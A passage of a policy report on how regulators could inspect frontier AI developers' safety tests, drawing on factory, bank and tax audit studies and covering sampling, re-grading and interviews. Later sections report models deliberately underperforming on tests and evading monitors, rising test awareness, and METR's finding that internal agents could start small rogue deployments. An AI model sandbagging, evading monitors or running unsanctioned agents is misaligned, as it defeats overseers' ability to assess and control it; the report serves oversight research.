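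A site visit does not help much if the inspector has a reason to overlook violations. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this system on 473 factories in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of factories above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely passed 29 per cent of readings, or about two-thirds of those that should have failed. Audits often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, so some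 auditors had probably not taken them.

In a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had engineers recheck a fifth of the readings, and in the second year paid accurate auditors more. False passes fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors signing up. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

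Illinois's annual audit and the White House accord both have AI developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. Large AI developers may care more about an auditor's reputation than a small textile factory does, but nobody has yet rechecked their auditors' work on the scale done in Gujarat.

Of the auditors' soot and dust readings, 73 per cent fell in a narrow band just below the limit, against 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. A desk reviewer could have noticed the auditors' cluster from a few hundred filed reports alone, at almost no cost, but would have needed the engineers' measurements to rule out an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning their smoke just enough to pass.

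### What companies do after a check

Telle's experiment also measured deterrence, because the agency checked many of the same firms again the following year. Of the firms it had not audited the year before, 41 per cent had a violation. The rate was 28 percentage points lower for firms that had received a visit and 12 points lower for firms that had filled in a self-audit form. Self-audits thus deterred violations, but less than half as much as visits did.

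The threat of a check had much less effect. Before the audits, the agency told a random group of firms by letter that it would inspect more often and could report serious violations to the police. The audits found violations at 41 per cent of these firms and 33 per cent of those that got no letter, a difference that could be due to chance. Telle's explanation is that the agency normally gave only a warning for a first violation, so firms lost little by waiting to be caught. He could not test this, and some firms may not have read the letter.

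Other evidence on threats is mixed. In a Danish tax experiment that Telle cites, letters announcing a 50 or 100 per cent chance of an audit raised compliance, but surprisingly little. Laplante and Rilstone (1996) found that inspections and the threat of them strongly reduced emissions from paper mills in Quebec, and that inspected mills reported more often. However, the mills had measured those emissions themselves. Results also depend on the measure used. In an earlier Norwegian study, Telle found that a higher chance of inspection was associated with fewer violations but higher emissions.

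In Gujarat, average pollution fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation in factories whose auditors had the new incentives. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance, so anyone who counted only breaches would have missed the reform's effect on the factories.

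Portugal's bank inspections in 2012 and 2013 were much more intensive. Supervisors sent 58 central bank staff and 289 outside auditors into the country's eight largest banking groups to go through individual loan files and, if they wished, question the borrowers. The banks largely did not expect such deep inspections. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2022) compares inspected and uninspected banks lending to the same firm, before and after the visits. Inspected banks became 3.7 percentage points less likely to lend more money in a given quarter to a "zombie" firm, one whose debts exceeded its assets. That drop is about a fifth of the average chance for any existing borrower, which was 18 per cent.

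The 2012 inspection covered mainly construction and real estate, and the banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. Inspectors had forced the banks to admit losses on these loans, after which the banks no longer gained by propping up the borrowers. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that a general fear of further visits did not cause the change. An AI developer might likewise fix its biology tests after a visit about biology and leave its cyber tests unchanged.

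The supervisors had picked the banks by size, so the result is less certain than Telle's. The effect was slightly larger when the researchers compared only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones. They did not compare the inspections with a desk review. The inspections took 153,000 working hours, which the researchers value at around €10 million.

*Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, compares 22 euro-area banks that had an on-site inspection of their commercial property loans in 2021 or 2022 with 15 that had an in-depth desk review of the same subject. It tracks how much money each bank set aside for every euro of bad loans. The figure rose immediately after the desk reviews, but the effect was gone after two quarters. It rose more gradually after the inspections, but the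 increase was larger and lasted at least eight quarters.

Supervisors chose both groups of banks by risk, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistics did not capture. Inspections also typically ended in binding orders and deadlines, while the desk reviews were mainly meant to compare banks and spot weaknesses, so part of the lasting effect may have come from the orders. A regulator that followed a desk review with equally firm orders might get some of the same benefit without a visit.

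### How quickly a visit's findings go out of date

American bank supervisors have compared visits with documents for decades, and the documents often do better. After examining a bank on site, supervisors give it a CAMEL rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) compared these ratings with a statistical model that used only publicly available accounts, and found that the ratings became noticeably less useful for predicting failure from the second or third quarter after examiners assigned them.

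*A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995), an earlier version of the work, ranked 9,880 banks at the end of 1987, once by CAMEL rating and once by the model. The model used seven figures from banks' quarterly reports, such as capital, overdue loans and income. The paper then counted how many of the banks that failed between April 1988 and March 1990 were in the worst tenth of each list. A random tenth would have contained about 10 per cent of the failures.

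| Ratings included | Banks | Failures in the worst tenth by examiners' rating | Failures in the worst tenth by the desk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters old | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters old | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters old | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

For the 2,008 banks whose ratings dated from 1986 or earlier, the figures were 59 per cent against 95 per cent. The desk model did better overall mainly because every bank filed new figures every quarter, while many had gone a year or more without a visit.

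This test is somewhat unfair to the examiners. Their ratings measure a bank's general condition and were never meant to forecast failure. If examiners spotted a weak bank and their intervention saved it, the test counted their low rating as a mistake. Banks also failed unusually often in the late 1980s, and their condition could change fast.

An old examination rating can add information to a bank's documents even if it is less accurate than they are. *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* (Lopez, 1999) describes work by Lopez and Beverly Hirtle on ratings from 1989 to 1995. They forecast each bank's next rating from its accounts, then added its previous rating to the forecast. This improved the forecast when the previous rating was up to 6 to 12 quarters old, but only up to 3 to 6 quarters for banks already in trouble. Lopez treats these figures as upper limits and considers yearly examinations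 reasonable.

Desk models also make many mistakes. *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?* reports that the models missed risky banks and flagged sound ones at rates in the low to mid 30s per cent. Many of the apparent false alarms later turned out to be risky banks, so the false-alarm rate is probably overstated.

### Correcting the filed figures

The desk model's accuracy depended partly on the visits. Examiners make banks record losses that they have put off, and the corrected figures go into the next quarterly report. Cole and Gunther think this is one reason the model came so close to the ratings at recently examined banks. If supervisors had stopped visiting and relied on the model, its accuracy would probably have fallen as the banks' accounts became less accurate, though the study cannot show by how much.

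*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) studied surprise inspections of Italian banks chosen almost at random. Inspected banks became more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, and the researchers infer that banks tend to understate their losses unless someone checks. The corrections in Portugal were modest. After the two inspections of company loans, the eight banking groups had to set aside a further €861 million and €1.1 billion respectively, about 2 per cent of the loans assessed each time.

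Supervisors can also force corrections without a visit if they collect enough data. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, studied how the Central Bank of Brazil uses software to monitor banks. When the software led to supervisory action, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak borrowers. To do this, an AI regulator would need test data in a standard format from every developer, which system cards don't provide.

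### What the cheaper check buys

In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office compared tax audits that the Internal Revenue Service carried out by letter with field audits, in which an agent met the taxpayer. An audit by letter cost $274 on average, about an eighth of the $2,278 for a field audit. Audits by letter also brought in more revenue per dollar spent.

The comparison doesn't prove that letters would have worked as well in the field cases. The IRS sends letters about simple points, such as a missing receipt, and agents to people with complicated affairs. Revenue per dollar also doesn't measure how much tax each method missed, or how the audit affected what people paid in later years. Still, where a single document can settle a question, the IRS's experience suggests asking for it. In an AI case, the question might be when a team set its threshold.

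Frequent filings should also be harder to stage than a rare visit. Gujarat's factories arranged the auditors' dates in advance, so they could switch on their pollution filters or run their boilers lower on the day. A bank that wants to mislead its supervisors on paper has to keep its figures consistent every quarter. But none of these studies measured how much staging took place, and Ranbaxy filed false test dates in successive annual reports.

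### How far the figures apply to AI developers

These percentages can't be carried over to AI. The Norwegian figures of 54% and 30% depend on the firms, the rules and the questions on the form. The direction of the results is more reliable. Independent people on site tended to find more than companies reported about themselves, and their findings went out of date.

There are too few frontier developers to repeat the experiments. To have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as Norway's, a regulator would need about 60 developers in each group. Statistical warning models are also impractical, since Cole and Gunther say that a model like theirs typically needs 50 to 100 observed failures. If ten developers each released four models a year and one release in ten involved a serious breach, it would take more than twelve years to observe 50 breaches, even if the regulator discovered every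 one.

The studies also relied on outcomes that people could count, such as whether a factory's smoke exceeded 150 milligrams per cubic metre or whether a bank closed. Without an agreed standard for elicitation, inspectors at an AI developer would have no comparable breach to count.

A regulator could compare how many false claims document checks and visits detect at one developer. It could draw 40 factual claims at random from the developer's reports, such as the number of runs, the model version or the token limit. Desk reviewers would first mark the claims they doubted, and inspectors would then check all 40 against the original logs. If eight were false and the reviewers had doubted three of those, the visit would have caught five that the reviewers missed. The count would have to exclude judgements such as "the model does not cross the threshold".

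Deterrence would be much harder to measure among frontier AI developers. Telle could compare firms that had been visited with firms that had not, and most of the 2,000 importers probably never heard about each other's audits. If one frontier developer were visited, all the others would soon hear about it, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

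## Inspecting test records, staff and live tests

A frontier developer keeps far more logs than an inspection team can read. Before inspectors check the developer's claims against its original logs, they need to know which claims they are checking, which model versions those claims concern, and how they will choose records. Bank supervisors and financial auditors have detailed procedures for this, and most of the steps also apply to AI tests.

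### Fixing the questions and the model versions

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, begins each inspection with a formal decision that states its subject and purpose. Under the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), the head of the inspection then agrees a written plan with the staff who monitor the bank from its documents. The head of the inspection also sends the bank a first request for information before the opening meeting. The ECB expects to publish a revised guide by the end of 2026.

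An AI inspection can start the same way, with questions from the desk review. Inspectors could ask whether the model in the hypothetical biology test averaged 46 per cent with the search tool, and whether the team ran any set-up that scored higher. A visit can't settle a question as broad as whether the biology testing was sound. Inspectors should also write down how large an error would matter. The developer's mark was 55 per cent, so an error would have to be at least nine percentage points to overturn the conclusion that the model was below the threshold.

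The inspectors also need to identify the exact model versions, because a developer may hold many snapshots of one model, with and without safety filters. The developer can supply a checksum for each snapshot, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors can match every run to a version if the test logs record this code, but not if the logs give only a product name. To check a system card, they need the released model and every snapshot the team tested for the card. To check a summary of risks from internal use, they need the strongest model that staff are using.

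The regulator must also decide how much notice to give. The ECB usually gives a bank a few weeks' notice, and at least five working days, but it can arrive unannounced when an event requires immediate action. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents and influence how staff behave. They also think surprise may add little where the evidence is hard to manipulate. A developer would find it fairly hard to rewrite thousands of old test logs convincingly, but it could easily prepare staff and a live test. A reasonable compromise is to announce the visit, order the developer to preserve all its records from then on, and keep the choice of tests and interviewees secret until the inspectors arrive.

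### Obtaining the full list of runs

Before choosing any records, the inspectors need a complete list of test runs from a source other than the evaluation team. Good sources are systems that record runs automatically for other purposes, such as the scheduler that assigns jobs to computers, the logs of the servers that run the model, and the billing records for each team's computing. In the biology case, the inspectors might find 4,000 question runs on the tested snapshot in the server logs but only 3,000 on the team's list. The other 1,000 could be a debugging exercise or the unreported fourth set-up that scored 60 per cent.

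Financial auditors have the same problem with sales or debts that a company has not recorded. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, states that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and has to sample from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can start from shipping documents. An inspector can use an AI developer's server logs in the same way, provided that the developer keeps them.

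The inspectors copy the list and number its entries before generating the random numbers that select the sample. Anyone who knew the random numbers beforehand could rearrange the list to control which entries were selected.

### Checking in both directions

The inspectors can now start from a published figure and work back to the transcripts. The 46 per cent should be the average of 1,000 marks, from ten runs of each of the 100 questions. They recalculate the average, open a sample of transcripts, and confirm that each contains the right question, the right model version and the answer that the marker scored. *RECLAIM (2026)*, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, applies a similar rule. Its auditors do not accept a printed number as verified, and a run without evidence gets a low score.

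Inspectors who trace the figure back to the transcripts would find a false average or an invented run, but not the fourth set-up, because no published figure is based on it. To find it, they work forward from the run list to the report and ask about every run missing from the report.

Some omissions are legitimate, for instance when a search tool crashed halfway through a batch. Inspectors can test this explanation by checking whether the team discarded every batch in which the tool crashed, including those with low scores. A reason written down on the day is also more credible than one the team offers during the visit.

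### How many transcripts to read

If a share *p* of the records is faulty, a randomly drawn record has no fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such records all have no fault with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty record, inspectors need this second probability to be at most 0.05, which takes a sample of *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. That is 59 records if 5 per cent are faulty, 149 if 2 per cent are, and 299 if 1 per cent are.

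The total number of records hardly affects how many inspectors need to read. At a 2 per cent fault rate, they need a sample of 145 from the 3,000 biology transcripts, and would need only 149 from three million. If they read 149 and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 2 per cent are faulty, but they can't conclude that none are.

In a similar example in the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who can tolerate a 5 per cent error rate and finds no errors in 60 items may accept the result, while two or more errors would suggest too high a risk that the true rate exceeds 5 per cent. The PCAOB says that a selected item the auditor can't examine, perhaps because the document is missing, should ordinarily count as an error. An AI inspector needs the same rule, because otherwise a developer could improve its result by failing to produce its worst transcripts.

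The fault rate to look for depends on what would change the conclusion. In the biology test, the model failed 540 of its 1,000 runs with the search tool. For the score to rise from 46 to 55 per cent, the marker would have to have wrongly rejected correct answers in at least 90 of those runs. That is one in six, so a random sample of 17 failed runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such error. Sampling from all 3,000 transcripts would be much less efficient, because most of them come from other set-ups or from runs that the model passed.

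This calculation does not hold if an inspector samples whole questions instead of individual transcripts. Suppose that two of the 100 questions are faulty, which spoils 60 of the 3,000 transcripts. A random draw of 149 transcripts would very probably include at least one of the 60. An inspector might prefer to choose five questions and read all 30 transcripts for each, because learning five questions is quicker than learning 80. That makes 150 transcripts, but the chance of picking either faulty question is only about 10 per cent. The same problem may affect *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations (2026)*, which reports no failures among 59 program changes from reruns of coding tests and derives an upper limit of 4.95 per cent for the failure rate. That limit holds only if the 59 changes are independent, and they came from only 25 tasks.

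The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, a 2 per cent fault rate is as hard to find as a 1 per cent rate, and the sample has to grow from 149 to 299. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors with complete research records and 90 minutes missed most planted faults. A larger sample does not help if inspectors never recognise a particular kind of fault, so the team needs people who have built and marked such tests.

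Software can reduce how much the inspectors have to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks (2026)* describes several tools for this, including Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with the UK's AI Security Institute, and Docent, which researchers used to find test sets containing unsolvable problems. The inspectors could scan all 3,000 biology transcripts for refusals and broken tools and read every one that the software flags. They should also read a random sample of the rest. If the software flagged 200, and the inspectors found no faults in 149 transcripts drawn at random from the other 2,800, they would have evidence that it had missed few of the faults they could recognise.

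### Combining the sample with other evidence

Reading 149 transcripts may be unnecessary if other evidence already makes a serious fault unlikely. Auditors express this with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the inspectors approve a report that contains a serious fault. Inherent risk is the chance that the fault arises, control risk is the chance that the developer's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the inspectors miss it.

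Suppose the regulator accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent. Capability tests are new and difficult, so it puts inherent risk at 80 per cent. The developer has a second person check its marking, and the regulator expects this check to catch half of the faults, so control risk is 50 per cent. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent, and the inspectors can read fewer records than they would without the check.

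| Share of faulty records | Sample for 95% detection | Sample if detection risk may be 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 41 |
| 2% | 149 | 103 |
| 1% | 299 | 207 |

The PCAOB's version splits detection risk into the chance that broader checks, such as comparing figures, miss the fault and the chance that the sample misses it. A document review would count as a broader check. If it had a 30 per cent chance of catching the fault, the sample needed at a 2 per cent fault rate could shrink again, from 103 to 86, making the visit shorter.

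The model's weakness is that somebody has to make up the percentages. The PCAOB writes that the model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors". On a first visit, a regulator should set control risk at 100 per cent, because it knows about the developer's checks only from the developer's description, which it still has to verify. This raises the sample at a 2 per cent fault rate to 138. The regulator should then reduce control risk on later visits if the checks prove to work. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent, which they aren't if the manager who wants a low score also supervises the person who checks the marking.

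### If the developer picks the sample

These figures all assume that the inspectors draw the sample at random. If 60 of the 3,000 transcripts are faulty and the developer chooses which 149 to hand over, it can take them all from the 2,940 clean ones. The inspectors are then certain to miss the fault, and would be even with a sample of 1,000. With a detection risk of 100 per cent, the audit risk model gives an audit risk of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, the same as without a visit. If the developer is deliberately hiding the fault, its own checks can't be relied on either, and audit risk rises to 80 per cent.

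An honest developer's selection can also mislead. Helpful staff tend to choose typical examples that are easy to explain and leave out crashed runs and confusing answers, where many faults occur. Inspectors can use such examples to learn how the test works, but shouldn't use them to estimate a fault rate. If the developer has to filter the records first, for instance to remove customers' personal data, the inspectors need the filtering rule and a count of what it removed. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to ask OpenAI how it had constructed the datasets they were analysing, according to Charnock and colleagues.

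### Re-grading, rerunning and comparing elicitation

The inspectors then re-mark the sampled transcripts without seeing the original marks. At least two people, including a specialist in the subject, should mark each transcript, because a disagreement between them may reveal an ambiguous question. Suppose they re-mark 60 of the 540 failed runs in the biology test and find that ten were correct. At that rate, 90 of the 540 were wrongly rejected, and the corrected score is exactly 55 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 61 per cent. Before drawing a conclusion, the inspectors would have to re-mark more failed runs and also some of the passes, since the original marker may have accepted wrong answers too.

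A new mark doesn't show whether the model failed because it lacked knowledge, refused or had a broken tool. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that access to the model's written reasoning helps distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit of ability. Inspectors should therefore ask for complete transcripts that include this reasoning, which developers often don't make public.

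Rerunning part of the test shows whether the recorded procedure produces the recorded score. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* recommends first checking that the rerun's inputs and software environment match the original's, because a mismatch could itself change the result. The rerun also has to be large enough. If staff run each of the 100 biology questions once, chance alone could move the average by about ten points either way, so they could not distinguish a score of 46 per cent from one of 55. Running each question ten times would narrow the range to about four points. This is cheap for short questions but can be expensive for tasks that take an agent many hours.

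A faithful rerun reproduces weak elicitation just as faithfully. Poor prompts or a low token limit affect every run, so one transcript would be enough to reveal them to an inspector who knew what good elicitation looked like. Since there is no agreed standard, the best available comparison is with the developer's own work when it wants a high score, for example when it prepares the coding results for a launch announcement. The inspectors can put the records of the two efforts side by side:

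- how many people worked on each, and for how long;
- how many prompts they tried, and how they chose the final one;
- the token limit, the tools, and the number of attempts per task;
- whether they gave the model extra training for the task.

If the launch team spent three weeks and let several copies of the model work together, while the biology team spent an afternoon on one prompt, inspectors can ask staff to apply the stronger set-up to the biology questions during the visit. A method that suits coding may not help with laboratory problems, so the gap in effort doesn't prove that the biology score is too low. But if the average score rises from 46 to 57 per cent, the published conclusion was wrong by the developer's own criteria, even without an agreed general standard of elicitation.

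### Interviews

The people who ran the tests know what went wrong along the way, which the person who wrote the system card may not. Inspectors should therefore talk to the engineers who launched the runs, whoever wrote the marking code, the staff who checked marks by hand, and the outside biologists whom the developer hired. They should also spend an hour with an engineer who maintains the job scheduler, who can explain the run list and has no stake in the biology result. Charnock and colleagues add that staff who build safety systems often have knowledge that nobody has written down, and that talking to them directly lets evaluators follow up an unexpected answer at once.

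ECB inspectors can demand explanations from bank staff of any seniority. They compare the written procedures with what staff describe. At least two inspectors attend every significant interview so that one can take notes. In an AI inspection, each interviewee should answer the same few questions alone, before seeing any records. Questions about specific events are useful, such as "When did you first hear the figure of 55 per cent?" or "What did you try that isn't in the report?" The inspectors then compare the answers with each other and with the dates in the logs.

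Small differences between accounts are normal, because people often misremember the order of events. Identical phrases from several people are more suspicious, because they suggest somebody prepared the answers. The most valuable result is a disagreement that inspectors can settle from a record. If the engineer remembers choosing the 55 per cent mark after the first scores came in, and the manager remembers setting it before, the version history of the planning document should show who is right.

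Charnock and colleagues note that employees can also withhold or change what they tell reviewers for psychological, organisational or legal reasons, and that teams may move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. An engineer whose shares in the company are worth millions has a reason to be careful. Inspectors should therefore interview staff without managers present, and speak to enough of them that the developer can't work out who said what. The final report should cite the record that an interview led to, without naming the person who mentioned it.

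Legal protection for staff varies. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. This may not cover the hired biologists. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors. Both laws are mainly for people who come forward on their own, so a regulator should also get the developer to promise in writing that it won't punish anyone for answering questions and that confidentiality agreements don't apply to the inspection.

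### Watching a test

In a walk-through, ECB inspectors follow a process from start to finish to see whether the bank applies it as described. At an AI developer, inspectors would pick a test on the day and ask the usual staff to run it. They would choose the questions, including some of their own that the developer has never seen. They would check the snapshot's checksum, the token limit and the filter settings on the screen, and then see whether the new run appears in the same database as the official ones. If it doesn't, the database that supplied the run list may be missing other runs.

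Inspectors can also learn from ordinary difficulties in running a test. A team that claims to have run a test a thousand times should be able to start it without much trouble. If staff spend three hours looking for the prompts, or the only person who understood the marking code has left, the developer probably can't repeat its published result.

Inspectors watching a live test will find it hard to rule out staging. The staff may work more carefully than usual, raise the token limit, or use a cleaned-up copy of the code. The inspectors should compare the demonstration with logs from before the developer knew about the visit. If the logs show that the published runs had a limit of 200,000 tokens and the demonstration used a limit of two million, the demonstration is evidence of what the developer can do, but not of how it ran the published tests.

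A model can also distort the result without anyone at the company intending it. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one part of its training. They also report OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, can deliberately underperform in tests and evade monitors designed to catch this. Such a model would score low in front of both inspectors and staff, and the transcript might look like a genuine failure.

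Inspectors can look for signs that a model is scoring below its real ability. They can reword test questions to resemble requests from ordinary users and see whether the score changes. They can compare the model with its predecessor and ask for an explanation if the newer one is better at everything except dangerous biology. They can also ask staff to train a copy of the model briefly on similar questions, which may bring out an ability that prompts did not. None of these checks is conclusive, and rewording the questions could fail if the model recognises every version as a test.

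### How access, data and computing power substitute for each other

Some of these checks need access to the model's inner workings, which developers are reluctant to give. On 25 November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho published *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which reports experiments on how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the model the auditor had access to, how many queries it could make (the data), and how large the auditing network was (the compute).

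In the fairness task, the auditor had to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 such models for the task. Asking more questions cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was fairly large, and using a larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap between the groups is a difference between average outputs, and anyone can measure that by asking enough questions.

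The manipulation task gave the opposite result. In this task, the developer sometimes answered a question with the model's response to a different question, and the auditor had to notice. Across 1,500 simple models, an auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. Its success improved with each further level of access, from the model's raw score to its last internal layer and then its first, which is closest to the question. With access beyond the final answers, more data also helped, up to about 100 questions per model.

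The lie-detection experiments used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The score was the chance that the auditor would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Seeing one internal layer, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. For Mistral's model, unlike the others, more data could make up for the missing layers.

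Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. This suggests that what inspectors request should depend on the question. Many runs are more useful than internal access for checking an average score. To check that answers come from the snapshot the developer names, inspectors may need internal access, or at least the checksum and control of the machine. If a developer refuses one of the three, inspectors can ask for more of another, but only for questions where one can substitute for the other.

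The auditors' average lie-detection score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, and more data often made it worse. A detector that works on models instructed to lie may therefore fail on a model that hides what it knows about pathogens. The other two tasks used very small models, many of the reported results are the best of 64 attempts, and none of the tasks was a dangerous capability evaluation. The study also didn't vary access to documents or logs, the main thing an on-site inspection adds.

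### Secure rooms, read-only access and company devices

Developers have good reason to worry about what inspectors might take away, because test records may reveal training methods to competitors and the biology transcripts may contain dangerous instructions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the information that auditors use into four kinds: structural, such as policies and organisation charts; procedural, such as internal reports; operational, such as interviews and incident records; and technical, such as logs and code. Technical information gives the best assurance but carries a greater security risk. Inspectors can follow this order and ask for code or model internals only when a question requires them.

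Banking offers a workable model here too. The ECB's inspectors have read-only access to the bank's relevant computer systems, so they can search and copy records but not change them. This protects the bank from accidents and the evidence from accusations of tampering by inspectors. Charnock and colleagues point out that the bank must also provide secured offices and individual workstations in a lockable room. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential under professional secrecy rules, and outside experts on the team must sign individual confidentiality agreements.

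An AI developer can add safeguards from other fields. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person's role requires, and escorts. In American patent cases, experts read a company's source code on the company's own secured computers, take no copies, and sign in for every session. For an AI inspection, this would mean inspectors working on company laptops in a locked room, with no phones or internet.

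A developer can log what inspectors do on a company laptop. If it can see which transcripts they open, it can guess their next question and warn the people they are about to interview. The European Commission's rules for testing models let the Commission have such logging switched off, but a developer reasonably wants some record of who saw its secrets. One solution is to write the log to a sealed file that the developer may open only after the visit or if a leak is suspected. The inspectors should also insist on keeping their own notes. If the developer reviews those notes for trade secrets before they leave the building, it shouldn't be able to delete a finding.

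Inspectors can preserve evidence without removing any secrets by taking home checksums of the run list and the transcripts they have read, because checksums don't reveal the files' contents. If a dispute reaches court years later, the regulator can demand the files and use the checksums to show whether anyone has changed them since the visit.

### Signs of a failed visit

A visit can go smoothly and still establish very little. These are the most useful warnings:

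- the inspectors received the run list from the evaluation team and compared it with nothing else;
- the developer chose the sample, or replaced selected records that it couldn't find;
- the inspectors met only managers and the people who wrote the report;
- most of the time went on presentations, and nobody re-marked a transcript;
- the developer no longer had the tested snapshot, so a rerun was impossible;
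- every record was perfect, with no crashed runs, abandoned prompts or corrections.

The last of these is justified, though it may seem unfair to a tidy company, because testing is messy and a file without any mess has usually been cleaned up. The copied working papers at BF Borgers, the Colorado audit firm, also looked complete.

Some of these problems are the developer's fault and others are the inspectors', but in either case the report on the visit should name the question that remains open and the record that would have settled it. Inspectors can fairly conclude "We found no faults" after reading 149 transcripts drawn at random from a list they had checked against the server logs. If the developer picked the transcripts, the accurate conclusion is that the inspectors could not establish whether there were any faults.

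## What outside investigators learned inside AI companies

The best evidence of what outsiders can find at an AI developer comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and whether they might escape human control. In early 2026 it assessed four developers together, and in the summer it sent investigators into OpenAI after a serious incident. METR had no legal powers in either case, and the companies set many of the terms. But it saw unpublished company records, which gives a rough idea of what a regulator would gain from seeing them.

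### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' full written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the work was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

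METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

An outsider could have reached part of this conclusion from system cards and public tests, but the rest depended on information that companies rarely publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions incidents that the companies reported to it privately, descriptions of their monitoring, and details of how they had designed their models. The design details, which METR calls crucial, showed that none of the four companies' best models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down, so anyone who monitors the writing has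 a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. METR also tested the models with their written reasoning switched off, but the test scores alone would have been weaker evidence. In a related exercise, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks to test how well the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent.

The terms protected the companies. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without METR disclosing that it had. Each company could remove or anonymise details about itself, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn that monitoring varied in quality, but not which company's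 was worst, which a regulator would most want to know. METR may have been more specific in the private reports, which the AI Office could request from the companies under Article 91. However, no company could veto the public report, and the draft they received a week before publication was a courtesy.

The findings also became outdated quickly. METR's assessment ended on 16 March, and OpenAI now says that the first message one of its agents left for others to find was posted on 12 May. METR had warned that agents would soon be able to sustain more robust rogue deployments, and it tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

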